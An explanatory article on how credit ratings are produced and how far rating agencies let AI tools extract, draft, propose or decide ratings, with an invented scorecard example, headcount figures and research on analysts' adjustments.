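# Human oversight of AI in credit rating

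## How a credit rating is made

A credit rating is an opinion, on a letter scale, of how likely a borrower or a security is to repay. Credit rating agencies issue these opinions on companies, governments and bonds backed by pools of loans, and investors use them to compare more debts than they could study themselves. Agencies have long used mathematical models, and they now also use AI tools to read accounts, draft reports and watch for signs of trouble. These tools include language models, which are systems trained on text that can read, summarise, write and reason in ordinary language. Analysts and committees remain responsible for the rating. Human oversight is people's ability and duty to understand, check, correct or stop what an automated system does. Its effectiveness depends on where in the rating process a person sees a tool's output and what that person can still change.

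### The opinion, its price and the line at BBB-

The best rating is AAA and the worst, D, marks a default. Plus and minus signs divide most of the letters into steps called notches, so BBB- is one notch above BB+. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) presents the letters as a ranking. The agency considers an AA bond less likely to default than a BBB bond, but neither rating is an exact probability or advice to buy or sell. S&P rates a borrower's ability and willingness to pay in full and on time. Hellstern and Eidecker's *Application of Moody's Ratings' Rating Methodologies* (2025) explains that Moody's long-term ratings also account for how much investors would lose after a default. Two agencies can therefore rate the same bond differently without either making a mistake.

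A single default proves very little about whether a rating was wrong, because a BBB rating allows for the possibility that the company will fail. Bad ratings show up in the record of many ratings over years, or when someone reviews the analysis and finds a mistake.

Ratings of BBB- or higher are investment grade, and ratings of BB+ or lower are speculative grade. "Investment grade" once referred to bonds that bank regulators and investors thought suitable for financial institutions. A downgrade from BBB- to BB+ is one notch, the same as a downgrade from A to A-, but it does far more damage because many investors and regulators have rules that depend on whether a bond is investment grade. Investors write minimum ratings into their guidelines, and a fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds cannot buy a BB+ bond. In the United States, the capital that insurers must hold against many of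 their investments depends on the ratings of those investments. A company that falls below investment grade can lose buyers who have formed no view of its finances, and borrowers with weaker ratings generally pay more interest.

Every way of paying for a credit rating creates a conflict of interest. Most agencies charge the issuer, which gives them a reason to rate generously and keep the client. A smaller number sell subscriptions to investors, who may own the bonds and so have a stake in the rating. Increasingly, investors also commission private ratings, which the agency shows only to the client or a chosen group. Egan-Jones, a small US agency that works mostly for investors, argues that there are fewer conflicts when investors pay. It made this argument (Egan-Jones, 2026) after the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to exempt it from a rule that bars agencies from rating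 for any client that supplied 10% or more of their revenue in the previous year. The argument is only partly convincing because, as SEC staff pointed out in their January 2025 report on the agencies, an investor who will use a private rating to set its own capital requirement also gains from a high one.

Rules and internal separation of staff limit these conflicts but don't remove them. EU law forbids an agency to let its fee depend on the rating it gives. S&P Global Ratings keeps analysts out of sales and sales staff out of ratings. These safeguards sometimes fail. In the 2024 examinations, SEC staff found that an analyst at one of the three largest agencies had voted on a company's rating while owning its securities. At a small agency, a senior employee with a sales role had discussed with an analyst the need to act on numerous ratings, and a hastily convened committee then acted on them.

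### From the accounts to a scorecard

Suppose Halden Pumps, an invented manufacturer, wants to sell its first bond and asks an agency for a rating. The agency assigns a lead analyst and a team. Hellstern and Eidecker give an approximate timeline for a first rating at Moody's, in which the longest stage takes two to four weeks and the other timed stages take one to three days.

The analysts begin by collecting information. Halden hands over audited accounts, budgets and forecasts, and its managers meet the team. Fitch Ratings' *Rating Process* also mentions site visits, teleconferences and comparisons with the issuer's peers. Some of what the managers disclose is confidential. For instance, Halden's finance director reveals that the company is negotiating the sale of its valve division and would use the money to repay debt. At Fitch, the analysts and later the committee have to consider whether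 they have enough information to give a rating.

Analysts next enter the company's figures and adjust them so that companies with different accounting can be compared. AI tools now also read accounts and extract the numbers. Halden reports debt of $600 million and earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) of $200 million, which gives a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 3.0. A note to the accounts also shows a pension deficit of $200 million. The analyst counts it as debt, since Halden owes this money too, and the ratio rises to 4.0.

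The adjusted figures go into a scorecard, a table of weighted factors that turns facts about a borrower into an indicated rating. The scorecard is part of a methodology, the agency's published rules for reaching a given type of rating. For the arithmetic, AAA, the strongest rating, counts as 1 and each notch down adds one, so BBB- is 10 and BB+ is 11.

| Factor | Weight | Score | Equivalent letter | Weight × score |
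|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business profile | 40% | 9 | BBB | 3.6 |
| Leverage (debt to EBITDA) | 30% | 13 | BB- | 3.9 |
| Interest coverage | 20% | 12 | BB | 2.4 |
| Financial policy | 10% | 11 | BB+ | 1.1 |
| Halden Pumps | 100% | | BB+ | 11.0 |

The weighted score is 11.0, which indicates BB+, one notch below investment grade. The weights are invented but plausible. Moody's Investors Service's *Automobile Manufacturers* (2021) puts 40% on business profile and 30% on leverage and coverage together. Analysts at S&P Global Ratings combine assessments of a company's business risk and financial risk into an "anchor" rather than adding up a weighted score, then consider whether matters such as liquidity or governance should modify the anchor.

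Small changes to the inputs can move Halden into investment grade. Suppose the methodology scores a leverage ratio of 3.0 as 11 and a ratio of 4.0 as 13. If the analyst, or a language model reading the accounts, misses the pension note, leverage scores 11, the total falls to 10.4, and the rounded result is BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Nothing on the scorecard would show that the note was missed.

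Judgement can have the same effect. A business profile score of 7 instead of 9 gives a total of 10.2, which is BBB- again. An analyst can't settle from accounting figures whether a pump maker's market position deserves a 7 or a 9. Business profile and financial policy together carry half the weight in Halden's scorecard and 40% in the manufacturing scorecard that Hellstern and Eidecker use. The indicated rating therefore already contains quite a lot of human judgement before analysts make any adjustments to it.

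### Indicated rating, recommendation and committee rating

People often use "the rating" for three separate results: the scorecard's indicated rating, the lead analyst's recommendation, and the rating the committee assigns. All three can differ, and only the committee's rating is the agency's opinion.

Moody's treats its scorecard as a starting point and does not expect the indicated outcome to match every issuer's rating. It gives two reasons in its methodologies. Some factors matter a great deal for a few companies and hardly at all for the rest, so a fixed weight would suit neither group, and analysts often include future risks in the rating through qualitative judgement. Hellstern and Eidecker give the example of a fictional maker of coffee and vending machines whose scorecard indicates Baa1 but whose assigned rating is Baa2, one notch lower. (Moody's Baa1 corresponds to BBB+, Baa3 to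 BBB- and Ba1 to BB+.) Their reasons for the lower rating include Chinese competition, a shift in consumer taste towards espresso and an 80-year-old founder and chief executive with no named successor. The company is also about to make a large acquisition, mostly with borrowed money, which raises its debt from 1.3 to 3.1 times EBITDA. On the forward-looking figures, judgement puts the possible rating at Baa2 or Baa3, above the scorecard's indicated outcome of Baa3 or Ba1.

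In the Halden case, the lead analyst writes a report recommending BBB-. The sale of the valve division looks likely, and the analyst thinks the proceeds will repay enough debt to justify a rating one notch higher than the scorecard indicates. That would be an override, a human decision to depart from the result of a model or scorecard.

The decision now passes to the rating committee, the group of analysts that votes on the rating. At Moody's it has at least three members and decides by majority. The lead analyst presents the case and a chair moderates. Depending on the credit's complexity, analysts from other groups may attend, along with accounting or legal specialists and credit officers from the unit that oversees the rating process. S&P describes its committee as a check on any one person's influence and on whether the analyst has followed the agency's criteria. A committee is an imperfect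 check, though, since at Moody's the lead analyst helps the chair choose the members, and everyone present normally starts from material the lead analyst prepared.

One of the five members of Halden's committee asks whether the buyer has signed anything, and the buyer has not. The committee votes four to one for BB+ with a positive outlook, meaning that the rating may rise if the sale goes through. The three results are BB+ from the scorecard, BBB- from the analyst and BB+ from the committee. Someone who compares only the scorecard with the published rating will see that they match, but not that the analyst proposed an override and lost the vote. Measuring an AI tool's accuracy raises the same problem, because "it agrees with the rating" could mean that it agrees with the scorecard, the analyst or the committee.

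Before publication, the issuer reviews the draft to correct factual errors and make sure that it discloses nothing confidential. Halden's unsigned sale has to stay out of the press release even though it took up most of the committee's time. CI Ratings' *How the Rating Process Works* places this check after the vote, once analysts have updated the report to match the committee's view. The order matters because an earlier draft can reveal the rating action under consideration, as SEC staff found when an analyst at one large agency sent one to an issuer before the committee met. In the United States the agency must also publish a form with each rating action that identifies the version of the methodology and describes the data behind the rating, along with a statement signed by a person responsible for the action.

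### After publication

Surveillance, the monitoring and periodic review of a rating after it is issued, lasts far longer than the work that produced the rating. Moody's analysts follow Halden's accounts, investor calls and reports to lenders, and they expect early notice of mergers or refinancing. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says in its *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026) that agencies must monitor ratings continuously and review each one at least once a year, or every six months for sovereign governments. Their controls for this work must be at least as strong as those for a new rating. The FCA adds that AI can help detect risk earlier, provided the agency governs it well and analysts still challenge the results.

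Some US-registered agencies send every rating back to a committee periodically, while others review ratings less formally and convene a committee only when something looks wrong. At one small agency, SEC staff found that some annual reviews had missed their deadline.

At the end of 2023, S&P had about 1.06 million ratings outstanding and 1,636 analysts, including supervisors, or roughly 645 ratings per analyst. That ratio overstates the workload, since many of the ratings cover separate bonds from the same city or state. Even so, nobody closely rereads several hundred files every year, which helps explain why agencies want software to decide which ones deserve attention.

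### Who checks the agency

Rating agencies usually have three lines of defence. The first is the analysts, their managers and the rating committees, who are responsible for getting each rating right. The second is the control functions, which are compliance, risk management and an independent review function, and which take no part in rating. The review function validates methodologies and models, meaning it tests whether they work as intended, and reviews them at least once a year. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. EU rules require at least a third of the board's members, and no fewer than two, to be independent, and forbid linking those members' pay to the firm's results.

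The main public supervisors of rating agencies are the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) in the European Union, the FCA in the UK and the SEC in the United States. ESMA registers agencies, inspects them and can impose sanctions. It can also demand the records behind any rating for at least five years. UK law requires methodologies to be rigorous, systematic and validated against historical experience. The SEC registers agencies as nationally recognized statistical rating organizations, of which there were ten at the end of 2024. S&P, Moody's and Fitch accounted for about 94% of the ratings outstanding at the end of 2023. The SEC registers agencies separately for each class of rating. In August 2026 it declined to register Egan-Jones for asset-backed and government securities, but the agency's registrations for companies, insurers and financial institutions stayed in force.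 The supervisors also meet in joint groups, called colleges, for the largest agencies. The SEC chairs the college for S&P, ESMA the one for Fitch and the FCA the one for Moody's.

Section 15E(c)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78o–7*, forbids the SEC and the states to "regulate the substance of credit ratings or the procedures and methodologies" behind them. The SEC can, however, act against an agency that materially breaks its own declared procedures, and the law requires agencies to keep effective internal controls over how they follow them. SEC staff therefore examine every NRSRO at least once a year, sampling rating files to check whether analysts followed the methodology. They do not assess the quality of the methodology itself. In the round of examinations that Carrier Management (2013) covered, one large agency and five smaller ones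 had not followed their own methodologies.

The SEC cannot tell a rating agency which model to use, AI or otherwise, but antifraud law still applies to ratings. The SEC can also suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to produce ratings with integrity. In judging that, the SEC must consider whether the agency's ratings for the class have been inaccurate over a sustained period.

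Day to day, the people who use a rating are left to judge its quality. SEC staff say that registration is no "seal of approval". That troubles US insurance regulators, whose capital rules rely on the ratings of any registered agency. In August 2024 a task force of their national association adopted a process for setting aside a rating that does not look like a reasonable assessment of risk and using the association's own assessment instead. Three months later the association was seeking help to build a due diligence programme for the agencies themselves, to reduce what it called "blind reliance" on their ratings.

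## What AI does in rating work, and what is left to analysts

A rating agency may use AI for tasks ranging from copying figures out of a PDF to choosing the rating. For oversight, the important difference between these uses is how much the tool decides before a person has to act, which gives four degrees of automation: extraction, drafting, proposing and determining.

### Four degrees of automation

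In extraction, the tool finds and organizes information. For example, it copies Halden's debt and earnings from the accounts into the agency's template, which analysts call spreading, or sorts the day's news by borrower. The analyst still decides what the numbers mean. This is mostly harmless, but the missed pension note moved Halden from BB+ to BBB- without anybody making a decision about it.

In drafting, the tool might summarise an investor call, write part of the committee paper or produce the first version of a press release. Unlike copying a number, this involves choosing which facts to include, which to put first and how worried to sound, and the analyst who edits the draft starts from those choices.

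When the tool proposes, it suggests a judgement the analyst would otherwise make, such as a score of 9 for Halden's business profile or a warning that Halden's rating needs a review. Nothing happens unless a person accepts the suggestion. Warnings only partly fit this description. If the tool flags Halden, an analyst opens the file and can disagree. If it does not, the rating stays where it is, and nobody may look again until the next periodic review unless an analyst notices the trouble some other way. By not flagging Halden, the tool can therefore more or less settle, for months at a time, that the rating needs no change.

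When AI determines a rating, its output becomes the rating and no person votes on it. A process in which a committee signs off afterwards, without the time or information to object, comes close to this, whatever the agency's procedures call it.

How much of the rating work a tool takes over depends on how it is used, not on the technology behind it. One language model could do all four jobs, while a scorecard, which is only arithmetic, already proposes a rating. AI agents make the boundaries between the jobs harder to see. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps. It could read Halden's accounts, fill in the scorecard and write the committee paper in a single run. The analyst would then receive a finished argument for BBB- and have to work backwards to discover that it left out the pension deficit.

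### What agencies say about their own ratings

Moody's has given a fairly specific account of its use of AI in ratings, though early in 2024 its executives mostly talked about plans. Quartz counted at least 33 mentions of generative AI on one earnings call, where Moody's president Michael West called it "an enabler to human judgment in the rating process". Robert Fauber, the chief executive, promised to be deliberate and transparent about using it in the rating agency.

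In Moody's *MCO Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the transcript of a call on 22 April, chief financial officer Noémie Heuland said that Moody's had spent several years automating the steps before the rating committee, including financial statement spreading and data gathering. It was now adding AI to those steps for large parts of its analyst groups. She described the committee itself as a discussion among people. Fauber added that the rollout picked up in the second half of 2025, after Moody's had done groundwork on its technology and its risk teams had worked through how to deploy AI appropriately in ratings.

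All of that is extraction, but Fauber also described something that may go further. Moody's is collecting more and more information from across its business, which Fauber expects to give analysts new insights and support the quality of ratings. Fauber did not say whether these insights would be extraction, such as a chart of Halden's peers, or proposing, such as a notice that Halden's margins look weak for its score. Neither executive named the models behind the tools, gave the share of ratings that involve the tools, or said how often analysts correct them. Neither said whether an analyst must check every extracted figure against the accounts.

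Moody's also publishes company-wide AI principles. It promises to keep people "at the heart of our insights", to monitor AI systems for systematic errors, to disclose the risks it cannot remove, and to be able to explain clearly how it uses AI. But the principles list no uses in ratings, so an outsider has little to check that last promise against.

The most concrete commitment for ratings is to keep commercial and analytical information separate in the rating process. That now depends on which files AI tools can open, as well as on keeping analysts out of sales. A tool that can search all of a company's documents could show the analyst covering Halden a fee letter in response to an innocent question.

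Regulators may be the reason that the uses Moody's describes stop before the rating decision. According to Fauber, they understand and expect that Moody's will use AI, and they want transparency and strong controls. He says it is straightforward to talk to them about speeding up a process, but a model that decides ratings raises harder questions about bias, data, governance and whether a person is in the loop. This is the company's version of private conversations, and it suits both of its audiences, since investors hear about efficiency and regulators hear that people still decide. It may well be true, but it is also the sort of statement that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, had in mind on the day of the 2024 call, when he told public companies to be specific about how they use AI.

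Morningstar DBRS, which describes itself as one of the four largest agencies, has said less about how its analysts use AI and more about how AI serves its readers. *Letter from CEO Kunal Kapoor* (Kapoor, 2026) includes a written interview with Detlef Scholz, the president of Morningstar's credit business, who said that the agency is integrating AI to publish credit opinions and research faster and to make its processes as efficient as possible. Faster publication suggests that AI drafts text, although a tool that formats documents or moves them through approval could also speed it up. The other uses that Scholz listed are for customers, such as helping them navigate methodologies and surveillance data. Scholz did not say whether AI proposes scores, flags ratings for review or prepares committee papers.

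Outsiders would find DBRS hard to judge even if it gave a fuller statement. About a quarter of its outstanding ratings are private, roughly double the proportion in 2019. Scholz says the methodologies are the same as for public ratings, but investors at large cannot compare the text or timing of the private ratings before and after the agency adopts a new tool.

In 2025, S&P and Fitch added prominent AI tools for people who read ratings to their research platforms. S&P launched Credit Companion in May, and Fitch launched a chat tool, Fitch Genie, in July. The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis* observed that agencies had publicly focused their AI tools on research and analysis rather than on generating ratings. Subscribers use these tools after the rating committee has voted, so the launches are not evidence for or against analysts at S&P or Fitch using AI before the vote.

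Some investors would like the agencies to go further with AI. The DESK reported that agencies' share prices fell heavily in the week that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released new analytics tools. Deepak Khurana, a fixed-income product manager at JP Morgan, argued that the agencies' models are outdated and opaque and run on stale data, and that AI could keep ratings more current. Scholz, however, complains that some rival agencies overshoot in volatile markets, downgrading too quickly and reversing the decision later. Faster ratings help investors when the news behind them lasts. But if Halden were rated BBB- and a rating that followed every headline dropped it to BB+ on Monday and restored it on Friday, a fund limited to investment-grade bonds might sell in between.

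### The software that agencies sell

Much of what the large agencies announce about AI concerns businesses other than ratings. Moody's Corporation, for example, owns both the rating agency and Moody's Analytics, which sells data and software to banks, insurers and other companies. In February 2026 Moody's (2026) told investors that a large US bank had deployed its software business's AI agents to write credit memos, and that the agents generate roughly 35% to 40% of each memo. Bank staff use these memos to set out the case for a loan. The bank owns the memo and makes the loan decision, and the process does not produce a Moody's rating.

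The 35% to 40% is a seller's figure about an unnamed customer, and Fauber did not explain what it is a percentage of. If it is a share of words or pages, much of it could be a description of the borrower and tables of ratios, which take less thought than the argument about whether the borrower will repay. Generating 40% of the memo also does not mean saving 40% of the work, because someone has to check the generated part, and staff may already have been copying much of it from last year's memo. Fauber said that the bank's analysts save hours and that this is worth millions of dollars, but did not subtract the cost of checking. Fauber's other figures, from banks in the Asia-Pacific region and the Middle East, are best cases, with decision times down by "up to" 80% and loan processing cycles cut by "as much as" 15 times.

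In 2024, Quartz reported that Moody's was preparing a feature in its lending software that would generate a credit memo "within seconds". The figure tempers that claim, because two years later most of each memo still came from somewhere else, even at a customer that Moody's chose to tell investors about.

S&P Global (2026) launched a competing product, Credit Memo Builder, in June. It gathers data from across the S&P Global group and speeds up the drafting of credit reports. The "credit analysts" in the announcement are customers' staff, like the underwriters and loan committees it also mentions, and not the analysts who vote on S&P's ratings.

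Moody's also sells its working methods in smaller pieces. In 2026 it released what it calls skills, instruction files that tell a customer's AI agent how to carry out a task step by step. There are skills for summarising an earnings call, comparing a company with its peers and building a "rating pitch", a slide deck on a company's sector, rating history and competitors. Moody's plans to add skills for credit analysis. A customer's agent could then follow Moody's steps, use Moody's data and produce something that looks a lot like agency analysis. It would still not be a credit rating, because no Moody's committee would have voted on it.

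Moody's also sells a product that comes close to determining credit decisions. On the April call, Fauber mentioned a clothing company that had bought this automated product, which cuts the time to a decision from days to minutes. He did not say whether a person approves any of those decisions. Moody's executives did not describe anything this automated at the rating agency.

The two businesses share more technology than this division suggests. In February Moody's described a common AI layer and a graph that links its data, built for both analytics and ratings, to improve how AI systems and analysts understand risk. If the graph attached a subsidiary's debt to the wrong parent company, the mistake could in principle reach both a bank's credit memo and a rating analyst's spreadsheet, but the rating agency would be accountable only for the error in the spreadsheet.

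### Where the saved time goes

Heuland told investors that Moody's is changing its workflows so that rating analysts spend less time gathering and formatting information and more time on credit analysis. The rating arm's adjusted operating margin rose 0.7 percentage points from a year earlier to 66.7% in the first quarter of 2026, which is consistent with that change but only weak evidence of it. When Scott Wurtzel, an analyst at Wolfe Research, asked how much of the gain came from AI, Heuland described the technology but did not give a figure.

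The arm's revenue grew by 8%, and the two margins imply that its costs grew by about 6%. Had costs kept pace with revenue, they would have been only about 2% higher. AI accounts for only part of that difference, because older workflow software, price rises and spreading fixed costs over more business also contributed. AI may have saved more than this, but if Moody's spent the money elsewhere, the margin would not show it.

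Record volumes are no better as a measure of analysts' work. Moody's rated more than $2 trillion of debt in the quarter for the first time, but more than $100 billion of that came from several very large financings connected with AI. A $20 billion bond from a technology company that the agency already follows may need less analysis than Halden's first bond. The number of first-time mandates, from borrowers new to the agency, is a better sign of workload, and it rose by 20%.

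Work also arrives in bursts. Fauber noted that six days accounted for 80% of March's investment-grade issuance. An analyst with three borrowers coming to market in one week benefits most from a tool that prepares the figures overnight, but also has the least time to check them.

In an invented example, an analyst follows ten companies like Halden and spends 40 hours a year on each. Entering and adjusting the accounts takes 15 hours, writing takes ten, and talking to managers, thinking and preparing for committee take 15. With AI tools, the accounts take six hours, including four of checking, and the writing takes seven, including three of checking. The other 15 hours don't change, so the total falls to 28 hours per company.

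The agency can now either leave the analyst with ten companies and twelve extra hours for each, which would be the deeper analysis that Moody's describes, or assign fourteen companies and keep the analyst's total hours about the same. With fourteen, each company still gets fifteen hours of conversation and thought, but a quarter of the analyst's time now goes on checking, which used to happen partly as a by-product of doing the work. An analyst who types in Halden's accounts comes across the pension note, while one who receives a finished spreadsheet has to look for a note that nothing in the spreadsheet points to.

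Checking is also the easiest task to cut, because a rating with unchecked figures looks the same as one with checked figures. If a manager expected the analyst to check in half the time, the same hours would cover sixteen companies. This kind of pressure existed before language models. SEC staff found that a small agency's performance system had encouraged analysts to produce ratings as quickly as possible, without regard to quality. The agency dropped the system, but SEC staff continued to find apparent weaknesses in the processes and controls behind its ratings. An agency that measures its AI tools only by hours saved would create a similar incentive.

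The tasks that tools take over first are often the ones that beginners start with. Spreading the accounts of thirty manufacturers teaches a new analyst where companies put their pension deficits and what a normal margin looks like. Analysts who start by checking a tool's output instead have to spot errors in work they have never done. This is a forecast based on the list of automated tasks, and it would take several years' intake of analysts to show whether it is right. Agencies could test it by having juniors spread some accounts by hand before seeing the tool's version, then compare the two. This would use up some of the time the tool saves, but the agency would learn how often the tool makes mistakes.

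### Counting the analysts

If AI lets each analyst cover more borrowers, this should eventually show up in the figures agencies file with the SEC. The table uses the registered agencies' reported figures for 2023, from the SEC staff report of January 2025. The analyst counts include supervisors, and the last column gives ratings per analyst.

| Agency | Analysts | Ratings outstanding | Ratings per analyst |
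|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | 1,636 | 1,055,822 | 645 |
| Moody's | 1,644 | 670,620 | 408 |
| Fitch | 1,133 | 263,223 | 232 |
| Morningstar DBRS | 505 | 63,437 | 126 |
| KBRA | 238 | 30,157 | 127 |
| A.M. Best | 156 | 8,349 | 54 |
| Japan Credit Rating Agency | 65 | 4,921 | 76 |
| HR Ratings | 60 | 1,998 | 33 |
| Egan-Jones | 20 | 14,249 | 712 |
| Demotech | 3 | 432 | 144 |
| All ten | 5,460 | 2,113,208 | 387 |

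The total number of analysts was about 7.4% lower than a year earlier, while the number of outstanding ratings fell by only 0.6%, so ratings per analyst rose by roughly 7%. This happened about two years before the AI rollout at Moody's sped up, so something else reduced the number of analysts. But one would expect the same pattern if software were replacing preparation work, so another fall for the same reason could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI.

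The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page lists a newer staff report, from April 2026. If that report follows the earlier timetable, its headcounts stop at the end of 2024, which is still too early. The useful comparison will be between each agency's headcount in that report and its headcounts for 2025 and 2026, because the small and medium agencies' share of all analysts had already grown from 11.4% in 2014 to 19.2%.

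The same filings count supervisors, which allows a rough check on junior jobs. If agencies hire fewer beginners, supervisors should make up a growing share of analysts. In the 2023 figures, they made up about 19%. Comparing agencies on this measure is probably not useful, because the share was 8% at S&P and 30% at Fitch, and that gap may reflect job titles more than how the two firms work. Changes within one agency over several years would be more informative.

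Company-wide employment figures are easier to find but less informative. *Moody's Corporation (MCO)* (Stock Analysis, 2026) lists 16,076 employees at the end of 2025, up 1.5% from a year earlier, after growth of 4.5% in 2024 and 5.0% in 2023. Revenue grew by 9% in 2025, so revenue per employee rose. But rating analysts were only about a ninth of the workforce in 2023, and Moody's sold its training business in December 2025, so staff growth could have slowed without any change in the number of rating analysts.

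All ten registered agencies report employing analysts, so none of them runs on software alone, but headcounts don't show whether an analyst works on every rating. Moody's puts its ratings to a committee vote. The signed statement that US rules require is weaker evidence of an analyst's involvement, because the signer need not have done the analysis.

Egan-Jones had 712 ratings for each analyst, more than S&P, even though none were for government securities. Those securities made up 85% of S&P's ratings. Without them, S&P had about 160,600 ratings, and even if only a quarter of its analysts had covered these, each would have had fewer than 400. An Egan-Jones analyst who worked 2,000 hours a year, all of them on ratings, would have had less than three hours for each one. As at S&P, the ratio overstates the workload if several ratings belong to one borrower.

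## What analysts' judgement adds to a rating

An analyst with three hours for a rating can do little more than fill in a scorecard. Whether that matters depends on what analysts contribute beyond the scorecard. Researchers have mostly studied this by comparing agencies' ratings with those a model would have given. The differences are large and have made some ratings better and others much worse.

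### Judgement, discretion and private information

Expert judgement in rating is the conclusion an analyst or committee reaches on a question that the evidence and methodology leave open. For example, two competent analysts could read the same files and disagree about whether Halden's market position deserves a 7 or a 9. Moody's made such a judgement when it downgraded Twitter. It rated the company's governance risk as highly negative because it expected "aggressive financial policies and concentrated ownership by Elon Musk", according to its statement quoted in Penn State Smeal's *Does Reputation Matter to Rating Agencies?* Musk's ownership was a fact, but expecting aggressive policies meant forecasting how he would behave.

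According to Fitch Ratings' *The Rating Process* (2023), a rating committee may vary the agency's published criteria to suit one company or transaction, and Fitch then discloses the variation and its effect on the rating. The committee can do this only if the criteria already cover the risk in question. Otherwise it needs approval for new or amended criteria. A committee could use this discretion to act on a well-argued view of the company, or to please a client.

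Private information is what the agency knows and the public does not, such as an unpublished budget.

Halden's analyst drew on private information, judgement and discretion in recommending BBB-. The analyst knew of the confidential talks about selling the valve division, thought the sale would probably go through, and was free to recommend a notch above the scorecard. An agency using AI tools can control private information and discretion separately, by loading a confidential forecast into a tool and deciding whether it may depart from the scorecard. The dispute is over judgement, specifically whether a tool's answers to open questions are as good as an analyst's. Most of the research cannot isolate judgement, because it measures the gap between a rating and a model's result, and private information or a wish to please the client can widen that gap too.

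### Adjusting the accounts

*Rating Agency Adjustments to GAAP Financial Statements and Their Effect on Ratings* (Kraft, 2015) studies how Moody's gets from a company's accounts to its rating. An earlier draft, Kraft (2011), sets out the method, which uses figures for US non-financial companies from 2002 to 2008. Kraft calls the difference between the rating indicated by the reported accounts and the rating indicated by the accounts after Moody's corrections the hard adjustment. The soft adjustment is the difference between the corrected indicated rating and the rating Moody's actually gave, and it covers matters such as management quality, governance and aggressive accounting.

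Halden's reported accounts imply a rating of BBB-, and its accounts with the pension deficit included imply BB+, so the hard adjustment is one notch down. The committee also chose BB+, so the soft adjustment is zero and does not show that the analyst proposed an override.

In the published paper, Moody's adjustments raised leverage ratios by an average of 70% and lowered interest coverage by an average of 27%, mainly because Moody's counted debts that companies had kept off their balance sheets. Leases were an important part of this debt, and in the draft, the leases that Moody's added back amounted to about half of total assets at the median restaurant company. But the median company's leverage rose by only 14%, so a minority of companies with large hidden debts probably pulled the average up. The hard adjustments lowered ratings by an average of 0.38 notches and the soft ones by 0.40.

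Companies with harsher adjustments also paid higher credit spreads, the extra yield that investors demand over government bonds. This suggests that Moody's was picking up real risk. The evidence is weaker than it looks for soft adjustments, because investors can see the rating when they price the bond and may be reacting to it. Kraft's draft has a better test for hard adjustments, since the adjusted accounts explained spreads better than the reported accounts did. The draft also suggests that soft adjustments may have been too conservative, because they lowered ratings by more than bond yields seemed to justify.

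Most hard adjustments follow rules that Moody's has written down, such as treating an unfunded pension as debt, so software could make many of them. The case for analysts rests more heavily on the soft adjustments, which can be tested against defaults without relying on what investors believed. Bonsall, Koharki and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Rating Adjustments Prior to Default and Recovery Rates*, compared Moody's ratings from 1992 to 2015 with the predictions of a benchmark model. In the two years before a default, Moody's adjustments became more pessimistic and lowered the rating by about one notch on average. The effect was much smaller for similar companies that did not default. The adjustments also helped predict how much lenders got back.

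Moody's may have become more careful as a default approached, or companies in trouble may have told it more. To separate these explanations, Bonsall and colleagues looked at industries where Fitch had a larger market share. Moody's adjustments there were more optimistic and predicted recoveries less accurately. A rival's market share shouldn't change what a struggling company tells Moody's, so the researchers concluded that concern for its reputation made Moody's more careful, and that competition weakened this concern.

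Bonsall, Muller and their co-authors found in *Do Rating Agencies Behave Defensively for Higher Risk Issuers?* (2022) that soft adjustments produced fewer missed defaults and fewer false alarms as companies became riskier. This may be partly because the agencies assigned better educated and more experienced analysts to the riskier companies. Judgement therefore seems most accurate where a mistake would embarrass the agency most. There is less evidence for companies far from default, including Halden.

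### Adjustments that favoured the client

Moody's adjustments mostly lowered company ratings. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined ratings of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and found that a top agency's adjustments mostly went the other way. A CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for it by selling layers of debt, called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first, so the top one can be AAA even if few of the assets in the pool would be. The agency has to decide how big the AAA tranche can be.

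Griffin and Tang compared the AAA share implied by the agency's model with the share the agency approved for 916 CDOs. In an earlier draft (2009), they reported that 84% of the adjustments made the AAA tranche bigger, and that the average addition was 12.1% of the CDO. The additions were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA share under the model. In the bottom fifth, $42.6 million of every $100 million qualified as AAA under the model, and the agency approved $69.4 million. In the top fifth, about $85 million was AAA, and the agency had added almost nothing.

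An analyst might have good reasons to depart from a CDO model, such as an unusually experienced manager or insurance that protects the investors. Griffin and Tang checked for such reasons and found that they did not explain the additions. CDOs with larger additions later suffered more severe downgrades. Part of this pattern could be mechanical, because an agency that returned to its model after the crisis would have cut the most generous ratings furthest, even if the loans behind them had done no worse than others. But the pattern is hard to read as skilled judgement.

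The agency also departed from its own standard without forming a view about any particular deal. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. With the adjustments included, the AAA tranches had on average the protection of a BBB tranche. Following the model would have produced better ratings, but still not good ones. This is because, as Kraft's draft notes, CDO models were very sensitive to small errors and underestimated how closely the risks of different loans were connected.

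Competition was probably part of the reason. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies made upward adjustments to their models' results when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. If a bank arranging a CDO couldn't agree with one agency, it could pay a small fee and take the deal to another.

Bonsall and colleagues cite work by Kraft on ordinary companies, in which agencies used adjustments opportunistically when a company's loan contracts tied its interest rate to its rating. A downgrade would have cost these companies money at once, so they had a strong reason to press for a favourable opinion. This gives some reason to doubt the agencies' argument, recounted in *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), that the complexity of CDOs made their ratings inaccurate but left other ratings unaffected.

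Analysts' judgement may also affect the limits that agencies now publish in advance. For example, S&P might say it could downgrade a company if its debt rises above four times EBITDA. Huang, Ozel and Wang (2025), in *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings*, collected such thresholds from more than 20,000 S&P reports published between 2008 and 2020. The company's rating and industry together explained 67% to 69% of the variation in the thresholds, which leaves up to a third for considerations specific to each company. S&P set tighter thresholds for riskier companies, as one would expect from good judgement, but it also set looser ones where conflicts of interest were stronger.

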